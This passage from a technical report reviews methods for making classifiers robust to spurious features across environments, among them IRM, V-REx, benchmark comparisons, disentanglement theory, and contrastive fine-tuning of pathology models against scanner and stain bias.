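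$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \phi(X) = h],$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both. Marginal and conditional invariance restrict how the representation is distributed. Under this condition its distribution can change freely, as long as a given value means the same thing everywhere.

The condition does not stop the model from using an artifact that is equally reliable in all the training environments. If grass predicted cows equally well in both countries, the model could still use it.

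### From a two-level problem to a gradient penalty

Let $R_e(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and split the predictor into a representation $\phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it. For the usual losses, the condition above holds when a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. IRM therefore solves

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

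The problem has two levels because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem, and the answer changes whenever $\phi$ does. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in four steps:

1. Replace the constraints with a penalty, $\lambda$ times a measure of how far $w$ is from the best classifier in each environment.
2. Choose a smooth measure. For a linear classifier with squared loss, the best weights are $w_e = \mathbb{E}_e[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}_e[\phi Y]$. The distance $\lVert w - w_e\rVert^2$ works badly, because as $\phi$ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, $w_e$ grows to compensate. Undoing the matrix inverse gives $\lVert \mathbb{E}_e[\phi\phi^\top]w - \mathbb{E}_e[\phi Y]\rVert^2$, which has no such jump. This is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, up to a constant.
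3. Fix the classifier. Halving $\phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty, so training could cheat. Setting $w$ to the number 1 and letting $\phi$ output the prediction itself prevents this.
4. Use the same gradient for other losses, such as the logistic loss.

The result is

$$\min_\phi \sum_e \left( R_e(\phi) + \lambda \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w\,\phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right|^2 \right).$$

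The derivative shows whether the loss in one environment would fall if we multiplied all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1. A model that relies on a spurious feature tends to make underconfident predictions where the feature is reliable and overconfident ones where it is not.

### The coloured digits

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset from images of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped it at random in 25% of the images, so the digit's shape predicts it only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

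The penalty is easy to calculate if the label, shape and colour are each $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is $\frac12(f - Y)^2$. Take a model that looks only at colour and outputs $+a$ or $-a$. The product of colour and label averages 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.6 in the second, so the two derivatives are

$$a^2 - 0.8a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^2 - 0.6a.$$

Ordinary training on the pooled data gives $a = 0.7$. The derivatives are then $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, and only $a = 0$ makes both zero. For a model that uses only shape and outputs $\pm 0.5$, the derivative is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ in both environments.

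| Average loss | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only, $\pm 0.7$ | 0.185 | 0.325 | 1.305 |
| Shape only, $\pm 0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The colour model's total training loss is 0.24 lower than the shape model's, but its squared derivatives add up to only 0.0098. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be about 25 before the shape model has the lower penalized loss.

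### Penalising differences in loss

The table suggests a simpler test, since the colour model's loss differs between the two training environments and the shape model's does not. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the losses to their sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\text{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big).$$

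This method, V-REx, can by design make a model worse in the environment where it does best, because the training environments show only the direction of a change, which may go further in deployment. The colour model's loss rises by 0.14 when colour becomes 10 points less reliable. At that rate, its loss would be 0.465 in an environment where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, worse than the shape model's 0.375. Group DRO instead minimises the loss in the worst training environment, where colour agrees 80% of the time and the colour model still has the lower loss (0.325 against 0.375).

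With neural networks on the actual images, the accuracies were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

These scores make IRM and V-REx look better than they are. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly based on its accuracy in the test environment, and Krueger and colleagues reused those settings. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random and trained with squared loss, IRM still clearly beat ordinary training in the test environment. But when they chose among the runs by training objective, the chosen model did notably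 worse than one that always outputs zero.

V-REx and IRM have different weaknesses. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure at two hospitals, and one hospital measures it with a noisier device. The best prediction for each patient is the same at both, so IRM can accept it, but the loss is higher at the hospital with the noisier device. V-REx would make predictions worse at the other hospital to close the gap. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly and IRM succeeded in simulations with this kind of unequal noise.

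V-REx beat IRM when the mix of inputs also differed between environments. Krueger and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits by varying the balance of classes, digits or shades, and V-REx did better in all three versions. It was still fragile, because few settings worked when the imbalance was strong. In a search over 340 random settings, V-REx did better than chance with 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of them in the three versions, while IRM never did.

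### How many environments are enough

The coloured digits have one nuisance feature and two training environments, an unusually favourable ratio. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label shifts the average of core features by the same amount in every environment, and that of $d$ nuisance features by amounts that depend on the environment. If the input is a linear function of these features, the ideal solution to IRM's two-level problem uses only the core features if and only if there are more than $d$ environments.

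With too few training sources, IRM can rely on unstable features. Suppose sick patients' scans are brighter than healthy ones by 2 units at hospital A and 1 unit at hospital B, and their contrast is higher by 1 unit at A and 2 units at B. Neither feature is stable, but brightness plus contrast differs by 3 units at both hospitals. If the noise is also the same, the best predictor based on that sum is the same at A and B. The sum then passes IRM's test and lowers the loss, so IRM will use it. Adding a third hospital where both differences are 1 unit would show that the sum is unstable, because it differs by only 2 units there.

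With few environments, a solution that uses only nuisance features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the core features do. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that enough sufficiently varied environments guarantee invariance in the linear case, but a hospital dataset might have five sites and hundreds of ways in which scans differ, so the theorem gives little reassurance in practice. They acknowledged that the number of environments required was pessimistic and said that two were often enough in their experiments.

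The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that behaves well only near its training data:

1. Draw a ball around the average nuisance features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the core features alone.
3. Outside them, predict as ordinary training would, from all the features.

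Only the few training examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty. With 1,000 nuisance dimensions of variance 1 and balls of radius 39, they make up less than one in 30 trillion examples, according to the bound in the paper. In a new environment whose averages are far enough away, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the model relies on the nuisance features as an ordinary model would. If the correlation between those features and the label has reversed, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

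This proves that a model can have a small penalty and still fail in environments unlike the training ones, though it does not prove that training will find such a model. Still, it removes the main theoretical reason to expect IRM to help in those environments. The same construction shows that V-REx and several related methods have this problem too.

### Meeting the penalty without being invariant

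Kamath and colleagues found a different flaw, which appears even with one nuisance feature and unlimited data. The two-level problem requires the classifier on top of the representation to be optimal in every environment, but the practical penalty measures only whether rescaling the classifier's outputs would help.

In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Let $u$ be the model's output when shape and colour both point to $+1$, and $v$ its output when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$. In the opposite cases the outputs are $-u$ and $-v$. The penalty is zero in both environments when

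$$0.9u^2 + 0.1v^2 = 0.9u - 0.1v \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8(u^2 - v^2) = u - v.$$

The second equation holds if $u = v$, so that the model ignores colour, but it also holds if $u + v = 1.25$. Of the four solutions, one always outputs zero, one uses only shape ($u = v = 0.8$), and two use colour. The practical method picks $u = 0.956$, $v = 0.294$, because that solution has the lowest training loss of the four.

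| | $u$ | $v$ | Test loss, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level problem | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.38 |

The practical version thus relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Adding environments where colour agrees with the label at other rates does not rule this solution out, because its penalty is zero whatever the rate. The method still produces this solution as long as colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in each training environment.

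The damage in this example is to the model's confidence. All three models follow the shape when forced to choose a class, so all three are right 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, the practical version did about as well as ordinary training. In the original coloured-digits setting, though, the practical penalty leads to the shape model.

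Even there, $\lambda$ is hard to set. If it is too small, the model still relies on colour. If it is too large, training can reject a model that uses shape, because the agreement rates measured in a finite sample are slightly off and the model no longer meets the constraint exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in three environments by half a point or less, the strict version of the practical constraint allowed only the model that always outputs zero.

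### When the disease is more common at one source

IRM's condition also fails when environments differ in how common each label is. Suppose a finding on the scan is present in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, at every hospital. If 30% of patients at hospital A are sick, a patient with the finding is sick with probability

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.10} \approx 79\%.$$

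At hospital B, where 5% of patients are sick, the same calculation gives 32%. The finding is a core feature and satisfies conditional invariance, but IRM would penalise its use because the same value implies a different probability of sickness at each hospital.

Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each label could solve the coloured digits as well as IRM does, because the digits and label rates stay the same across environments. If one environment had more sevens and fewer fives, matching would penalize a harmless difference in shape, whereas IRM would not.

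Most work on domain generalisation assumes that label frequencies stay fixed, as Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*. They bound the error in a new environment by the error in the training environments plus two terms, one for changed label frequencies and one for changes in how each class looks. The first is

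$$\sum_c \left|\pi_{\text{new}}(c) - \pi_{\text{train}}(c)\right| R_c,$$

where $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$ and $R_c$ the training error on it. If a model misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, moving from hospital B to hospital A adds up to $0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 6.25$ points, even if every class looks exactly the same.

### Benchmarks against ordinary training

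By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets under one protocol, DomainBed. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods, including CORAL and gradient reversal.

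One of the datasets, PACS, has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training averaged 85.7% on the held-out style, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite. Part of that improvement probably came from using a larger network than most earlier work. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx under the same protocol on four of the datasets:

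| | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

The standard errors on PACS are 0.5 to 1.1 points, so its three scores are practically indistinguishable. The first column is more damaging to IRM, which was designed for problems like the coloured digits. Each score in that column is an average over three tests, each with a different environment held out. The settings were chosen using validation data from the training environments, and without access to the test environment, IRM's advantage disappeared.

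The other columns are less informative about artifacts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes how images look but probably not which label is right. For example, a horse should be labelled a horse in both a sketch and a photograph. One classifier can therefore be correct in every environment, and ordinary training can find it with enough varied data. DomainBed thus provides good evidence that special objectives add little when only the style changes, but little evidence that ordinary training is safe when an artifact predicts the label.

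WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects shifts that arise in real applications, and its results followed a similar pattern. One task is to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews written by people absent from the training data. On the public leaderboard, ordinary training scored 72.0%, CORAL 71.1%, IRM 70.3% and group DRO 70.0%. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, scores ranged from 52.4% (IRM) to 54.2% (ordinary training).

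These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, and pretrained models leave little room for improvement on PACS. A linear classifier on a large CLIP model scores 98.6% on it, perhaps because the web images CLIP learned from included many drawings and paintings.

#### The 2026 benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested whether newer methods have done better. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, using 7,402 networks trained on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video with sound. It concluded that the gains were marginal and that no method was consistently best.

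Their own tables are somewhat kinder to the specialised methods. These are average accuracies on held-out environments after training on several others:

| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

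MBCD was the best method in the first row but did worse than ordinary training in the other two. MOOSA beat ordinary training in all ten such comparisons, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. It gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of signal from another, and does not directly enforce invariance across environments. JAT, which uses gradient reversal, also beat ordinary training in all ten, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. "Marginal" fairly describes the sentiment results but not the motor-fault results. Models trained on the target still did much better.

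Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested models on new datasets and new phone positions on the body. Position mattered more than one might expect, as a simple classifier could distinguish two positions within one study more easily than two studies that used the same position.

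Few of the 12 alternative training objectives consistently beat ordinary training. Changing the network's architecture alone helped more, and combinations of architecture, pretraining and objective often beat their individual parts, though which combination worked depended on the network and the type of shift. Using data from the training environments to choose among saved versions of the model captured only 53% of the available improvement for new datasets and 26% for new positions, so developers relying on that data would have missed some of the better models.

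### Telling the model where the data came from

All these methods are designed to learn one rule that ignores the source. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, argue that this is sometimes the wrong goal. If the best answer for the same input differs between environments, a model that does not know the environment cannot give the best answer in all of them. They propose ordinary training with a description of the environment, $m$, as an extra input, so the model learns $f(x, m)$ instead of $f(x)$.

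With unlimited data, knowing $m$ can never increase the lowest achievable error, because the model could ignore it. Zhu and colleagues prove that knowing $m$ reduces this error by at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ if the best answer for any $x$ and $m$ is more probable than the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, and if two randomly drawn descriptions lead to different best answers for at least a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the reduction is at least 6 percentage points. If one classifier is best in every environment, the gain is zero, which helps to explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat on PACS.

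The experiments fit this account to varying degrees:

| Task | Description given to the model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment as judged by one annotator | The annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star rating of a review | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv3 model | The style, in words | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PACS, large CLIP model | The style, in words | 98.6% | 98.6% |

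There is reason to be cautious about the first result. D3G, a rival method that also used the profiles, reached only 54.2%, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education barely helped to predict the ratings of new annotators. If some of the same people labelled both the training and the test sentences, a model could use a detailed profile to recognise individual annotators. The review experiment is a better test because all 1,334 of its test reviewers were new. Its gain was only 1.2 points, barely more than the standard error of 1.1 points for the model without the extra reviews.

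#### Which side is right

Zhu and colleagues have the better argument when annotators hold different opinions. No single answer is right for everyone, and a model forced to ignore the annotator predicts a compromise. The description of the annotator must still be informative for people who were not in the training data, and an ID number is not.

The argument for stability is stronger when the artifact is a scanner's rings or a technician's metal token. The token does not change what clouding of the lung means, and its link to pneumonia may not hold at the next hospital. Giving the model the hospital's identity as an input would only make that shortcut easier to learn. IRM or V-REx may help if the link visibly varies between sources and the sources outnumber the ways they can differ, but benchmark results give little reason to expect a large gain over ordinary training.

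Differences in disease rates are the hardest case, because knowing the source really does help predict disease. With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals in the earlier example, a model that relies only on the finding is wrong for 10% of patients at each. A model that also uses the hospital makes fewer errors by labeling everyone at B healthy, since even a patient with the finding there is more likely healthy than sick. Its error falls to 5% at B and 7.5% overall, but it no longer detects any sick patients at B.

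That rule is the most accurate for those two hospitals, but it is useless to a doctor at B. Reporting probabilities avoids this problem. At B, the risk is 32% with the finding and 0.6% without it, so the doctor can still see whom to examine first. However, the hospitals' recorded rates must reflect how common pneumonia actually is among their patients. If a hospital's rate is high partly because it labels doubtful cases as pneumonia, as Zech and colleagues suspected of Mount Sinai, a model that uses the hospital's identity will reproduce the hospital's labelling habits along with its patients' true risk.

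## Separating content from nuisance, and what matched pairs add

If a representation stored information about the disease and the scanner in separate numbers, developers could delete the scanner's numbers and keep the rest. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, meaning that each part corresponds to a separate cause of the data, so changing one cause, such as the scanner, changes only one part. Many researchers hoped to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images, which would make artifact labels and data from several hospitals unnecessary.

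### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. The reason is easiest to see with two independent Gaussian causes. Let $z_1$ be the clouding of the lung and $z_2$ the brightness setting of the scanner, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

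$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. They contain the same information, since $z_1 = (u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2 = (u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. A process that makes images from $(z_1, z_2)$ therefore produces exactly the same data as one that starts from $(u_1, u_2)$ and converts them to $(z_1, z_2)$ before making the images. A method cannot determine which pair is the right one from unlabelled images alone, however many it has. The choice matters because a classifier that used $u_1$ to measure disease would give a reading 0.71 higher whenever the brightness rose by 1.

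The theorem covers any set of two or more independent causes with a probability density, including those whose joint distribution a rotation would change. With uniform causes, for example, we can convert each value to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate, and convert back.

Real images might still have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images with known causes. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them.

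On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that had worked on one dataset did at least as well on another as randomly chosen settings 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if the disentanglement measure changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always count the same representations as disentangled.

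Locatello and colleagues also found no evidence that more disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. That result is weaker than it sounds, because few of the models were well disentangled.

### How a pair rules out the wrong answer

Suppose we scan the same patient twice and raise only the brightness, by 1 unit. In the original coordinates, $z_1$ stays fixed and $z_2$ changes. In the rotated coordinates, both change, $u_1$ by 0.71 and $u_2$ by $-0.71$. Requiring one coordinate to stay the same within every such pair therefore rules out the rotated representation.

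*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) studies pairs for which someone has recorded which causes the two examples share. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that it is enough to know how many causes changed. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The causes are independent and vary continuously.
2. Each image corresponds to exactly one combination of causes, and small changes in the causes make small changes in the image.
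3. For every cause, some pairs of pairs have only that cause in common among the things they share. If one pair shares clouding and position, and another shares clouding and brightness, the overlap singles out clouding.
4. The number of changed causes is fixed and known, and there are unlimited pairs.

Any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of the pairs must recover each cause separately, though the order and scale of the causes may differ.

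In practice the number of changed causes is unknown, so their method estimates it. The encoder gives each image a probability distribution for every coordinate. For each pair, the method measures how much the two distributions differ on each coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first two coordinates count as shared. It replaces both images' values on the shared coordinates with their average and reconstructs the images.

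On five datasets, models trained this way were clearly and consistently more disentangled than unsupervised ones, and they did best when few causes changed at a time. The reconstruction error on the pairs also helped identify the better models, so no labels were needed to choose among them.

However, two of the conditions fail for the problem in this report. The theorem requires the causes to be independent, but a spurious correlation is a dependence between them. Pairs of scans of the same tissue also share everything about the tissue, so they cannot separate clouding from position.

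### Recovering the shared part as a whole

A model can learn to ignore a scanner by separating everything the two views share from everything that can differ, without also separating clouding from position. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for this kind of separation that allows the causes to depend on each other. The paper calls the shared part content, $c$, and the part that can differ style, $s$. Here the style is the nuisance.

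The guarantee requires that both views have exactly the same content and that every style variable has some chance of changing. As before, each image must correspond smoothly to one combination of causes, and the number of content dimensions $n_c$ must be known. Every combination of content and style must also be possible. Sick patients can therefore be more common on one scanner, but the guarantee no longer applies if all of them were scanned on it.

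The encoder $g$ turns each image into $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views. The first term makes the views' representations alike. An encoder could achieve that by giving every image the same output, so the second term rewards entropy $H$, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the whole range. The proof has three steps:

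1. A perfect solution exists. Take the true content and rescale it so that it spreads evenly between 0 and 1. The two views then match exactly and the entropy is at its maximum, so any other solution that minimises the loss must achieve both as well.
2. Such a solution cannot depend on style. If it did, its output would change as the style varied within some small region. Pairs whose style changes within that region occur with positive probability, and their outputs would differ, which contradicts the exact match.
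3. It cannot lose content either, because a smooth function of the content whose output fills the whole range evenly has to be reversible.

The theorem treats style as continuous, but scanner identity is categorical. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to hold more broadly but do not prove it.

In simulations, the learned representation explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It also explained 7% of the variation in style in the simplest simulation and 80% in one where style depended on content. If content predicts style, a representation made only of content will predict it too. A probe can therefore detect the scanner even if the separation succeeded, just as a probe given only the correct diagnosis could often identify the hospital.

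### The contrastive objective

Entropy is hard to compute for a large network, so most methods replace it with a matching game. The usual loss, InfoNCE, works like this:

1. Take $K$ images and make two views of each.
2. Turn every view into a vector $z$ of length 1.
3. Compare the first view of image $i$ with the second view of every image, including its own partner. The similarity of two vectors is their dot product.
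4. Divide the similarities by a temperature $\tau$, a small number that magnifies the differences between them, and convert them into probabilities.
5. Penalise the model according to how little probability it gives to the true partner.

$$\mathcal L = -\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^K \exp(z_i\cdot z_j'/\tau)}.$$

The numerator pulls partners together, while the denominator pushes different images apart. With many images, pushing them apart has nearly the same effect as maximising entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem therefore explains why, under their assumptions, this kind of training isolates content.

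Under this loss, content is whatever the two views have in common. Suppose 900 patients are split evenly between two scanners, and both views of each patient come from the same scanner. A model that recognises only the scanner can rule out half of the candidates, which lowers its loss from $\ln 900 \approx 6.80$ to $\ln 450 \approx 6.11$. Training therefore teaches the model to encode the scanner. If the views differ in something that matters for the diagnosis, training also teaches the model to discard it.

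#### What common augmentations keep and discard

Most image models make their views by augmentation, which means altering one photograph in two random ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested what different alterations preserve, using computer-generated images of seven kinds of object whose position, colour and lighting they controlled. The last two columns give the share of variation that the representation explains:

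| Alteration | Accuracy on kind of object | Background colour | Object position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 42% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Large crops | 28% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 100% | 0.02 | 0.69 |

As expected, changing the colours made the representation lose colour. The third row is more surprising, because 14% accuracy is no better than guessing among seven kinds. The crops cannot have hidden the object too often, since adding colour changes raised the accuracy to 100%. The background colour probably made matching the views so easy that the model learned little else. An artifact shared by both views can therefore keep a model from learning the content in contrastive training, much as it does in ordinary training.

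The table also shows how hard it is to find an alteration that changes only one nuisance. No standard image edit reproduces the difference between two scanners, and strong colour changes could remove stain colours that help a pathologist.

#### Pairing by label

When matched pairs are different patients with the same diagnosis, rather than two scans of one patient, everything that varies among sick patients counts as nuisance, including how the disease looks. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) tested this kind of matching on artificial data with an easy spurious feature and a stable feature. The stable feature was arranged in alternating slabs, like the one that Shah and colleagues' networks ignored. Models trained to match inputs of the same class did not learn the slabs. Accuracy in the new environment rose to 78% when the representation had to be independent of the environment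 only among inputs with the same value of the stable feature. That value is unknown in real data, so the paper proposes matching views of the same object instead.

### The same tissue under 91 conditions

Pathologists can scan one piece of tissue on several scanners, which makes pathology a good test of these ideas. PLISM, a public dataset, contains slices of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and each digitised on seven scanners, for 91 combinations. A later release aligns the slides, so the same 16,278 locations are available under every combination.

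*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses these pairs to adjust seven existing foundation models. The method, SPECTRA, dates from November 2026. It trains small add-on matrices that amount to less than 5% of each model's parameters and needs no diagnoses. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose two combinations of scanner and stain, $a$ and $b$, and 900 tissue locations.
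2. Take the image of one location under $a$.
3. Find its counterpart among the 900 images under $b$, using the contrastive loss with $\tau = 0.07$.
4. Repeat for every location and in the other direction.

All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so recognising either one does not help the model find the match. If the candidates came from different conditions, the model could lower its loss by learning which conditions were paired.

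The loss also favors removing scanner information from the vector over leaving it there unused. Each vector has a fixed length, so any part that describes the scanner leaves less for the tissue. Suppose two images of the same location have identical tissue parts, while those of different locations have a similarity of 0.4. If the whole vector describes tissue, the match's similarity is 0.6 higher than that of each of the other 899 candidates, and the match gets a probability of 85%. If a third of the squared length describes the scanner, in directions unrelated to tissue, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the probability falls to 25%.

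This pressure acts on the output of two small networks between the foundation model and the loss. The team discards these networks after training. The foundation model can therefore keep some of the information they removed.

#### What improved

The team trained on five scanners and ten stains, which gives 50 combinations. Of the other 41, 20 had a new scanner, 15 a new stain and 6 both. The tissue locations were the same in both sets, so the test below measures whether the models can handle new equipment and stains, but not new tissue. The models had to find the counterpart of an image among 256 candidates:

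| Model | Robustness index | Match found across scanners | Match found across stains | AUROC on 38 cancer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 69.6% → 89.7% | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75.2% → 99.1% | 56.0% → 88.3% | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9% → 99.7% | 76.1% → 91.3% | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 69.6% → 90.3% | 0.679 → 0.688 |

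The first and last rows show the largest and smallest gains (0.366 and 0.048) in the robustness index, which is higher when an image's neighbours share its biology rather than its hospital. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team also used the index to decide when to stop training. Performance on the cancer tasks, which the team did not use for that decision, improved for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. Predictions of gene activity from tissue images also improved slightly on average for every model, though results on individual tasks were mixed.

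Most of the benefit came early in training. The team trained for 500 steps, but the versions it selected all came from steps 100 to 200, before the first full pass through the images was complete.

#### What got worse

Accuracy on TCGA-uniform, a dataset of 32 cancer types, fell in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and test, by an average of 5.0 points across those 20. The dataset comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection in which each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the site can infer the cancer type. The lower scores may mean that the models stopped using this shortcut, or that they lost real biological information. The team says that its experiments cannot distinguish the two. A test on TCGA-like images from institutions that contributed several cancer types would help.

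Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, also got worse for four of the seven models. For three of those four, the decline was larger than the variation between training runs. Anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which patients need further tests would have to recalibrate the adjusted models.

#### A second set of results

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on a wider range of models. Fine-tuning raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node images partly followed the medical centre and was unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, it followed the presence of cancer and no longer followed the centre. None of the five centres in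 that test had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals.

The method did not repair every model equally well. The original Phikon rose only from 0.476 to 0.630, and reached 0.244 on the lymph-node images. Waiv, the company behind the study, has released two of the adjusted models but not the training method, so other researchers can check the results for those two but cannot apply the method to their own models.

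### Splitting disease from confounder with labels

When nobody can scan the same patient twice, labels for the nuisance can take the place of pairs. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. Their networks turn an image into two short vectors. One, $z_1$, has to predict the disease and the other, $z_2$, the confounder, which is their term for the nuisance feature. Training minimises

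$$\tfrac12\big(L_{\text{disease}}(z_1) + L_{\text{confounder}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two vectors depend on each other. One version of $D$ is distance correlation, which compares the distances between patients in $z_1$ with those in $z_2$ and is zero only if the vectors are independent. Another, MINE, trains a second network to estimate the information that the vectors share.

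They tested the methods on chest X-rays, with effusion as the disease and sex as the confounder, and on retinal scans, with drusen (small deposits under the retina) as the disease and an artificial filter as the confounder. Disease and confounder agreed in 95% of training images but only 5% of images in the test below. "Leak" is how accurately a simple classifier can predict the confounder from $z_1$ on balanced data, where 50% is ideal.

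| Method | Effusion, AUROC | Sex leak | Drusen, AUROC | Filter leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
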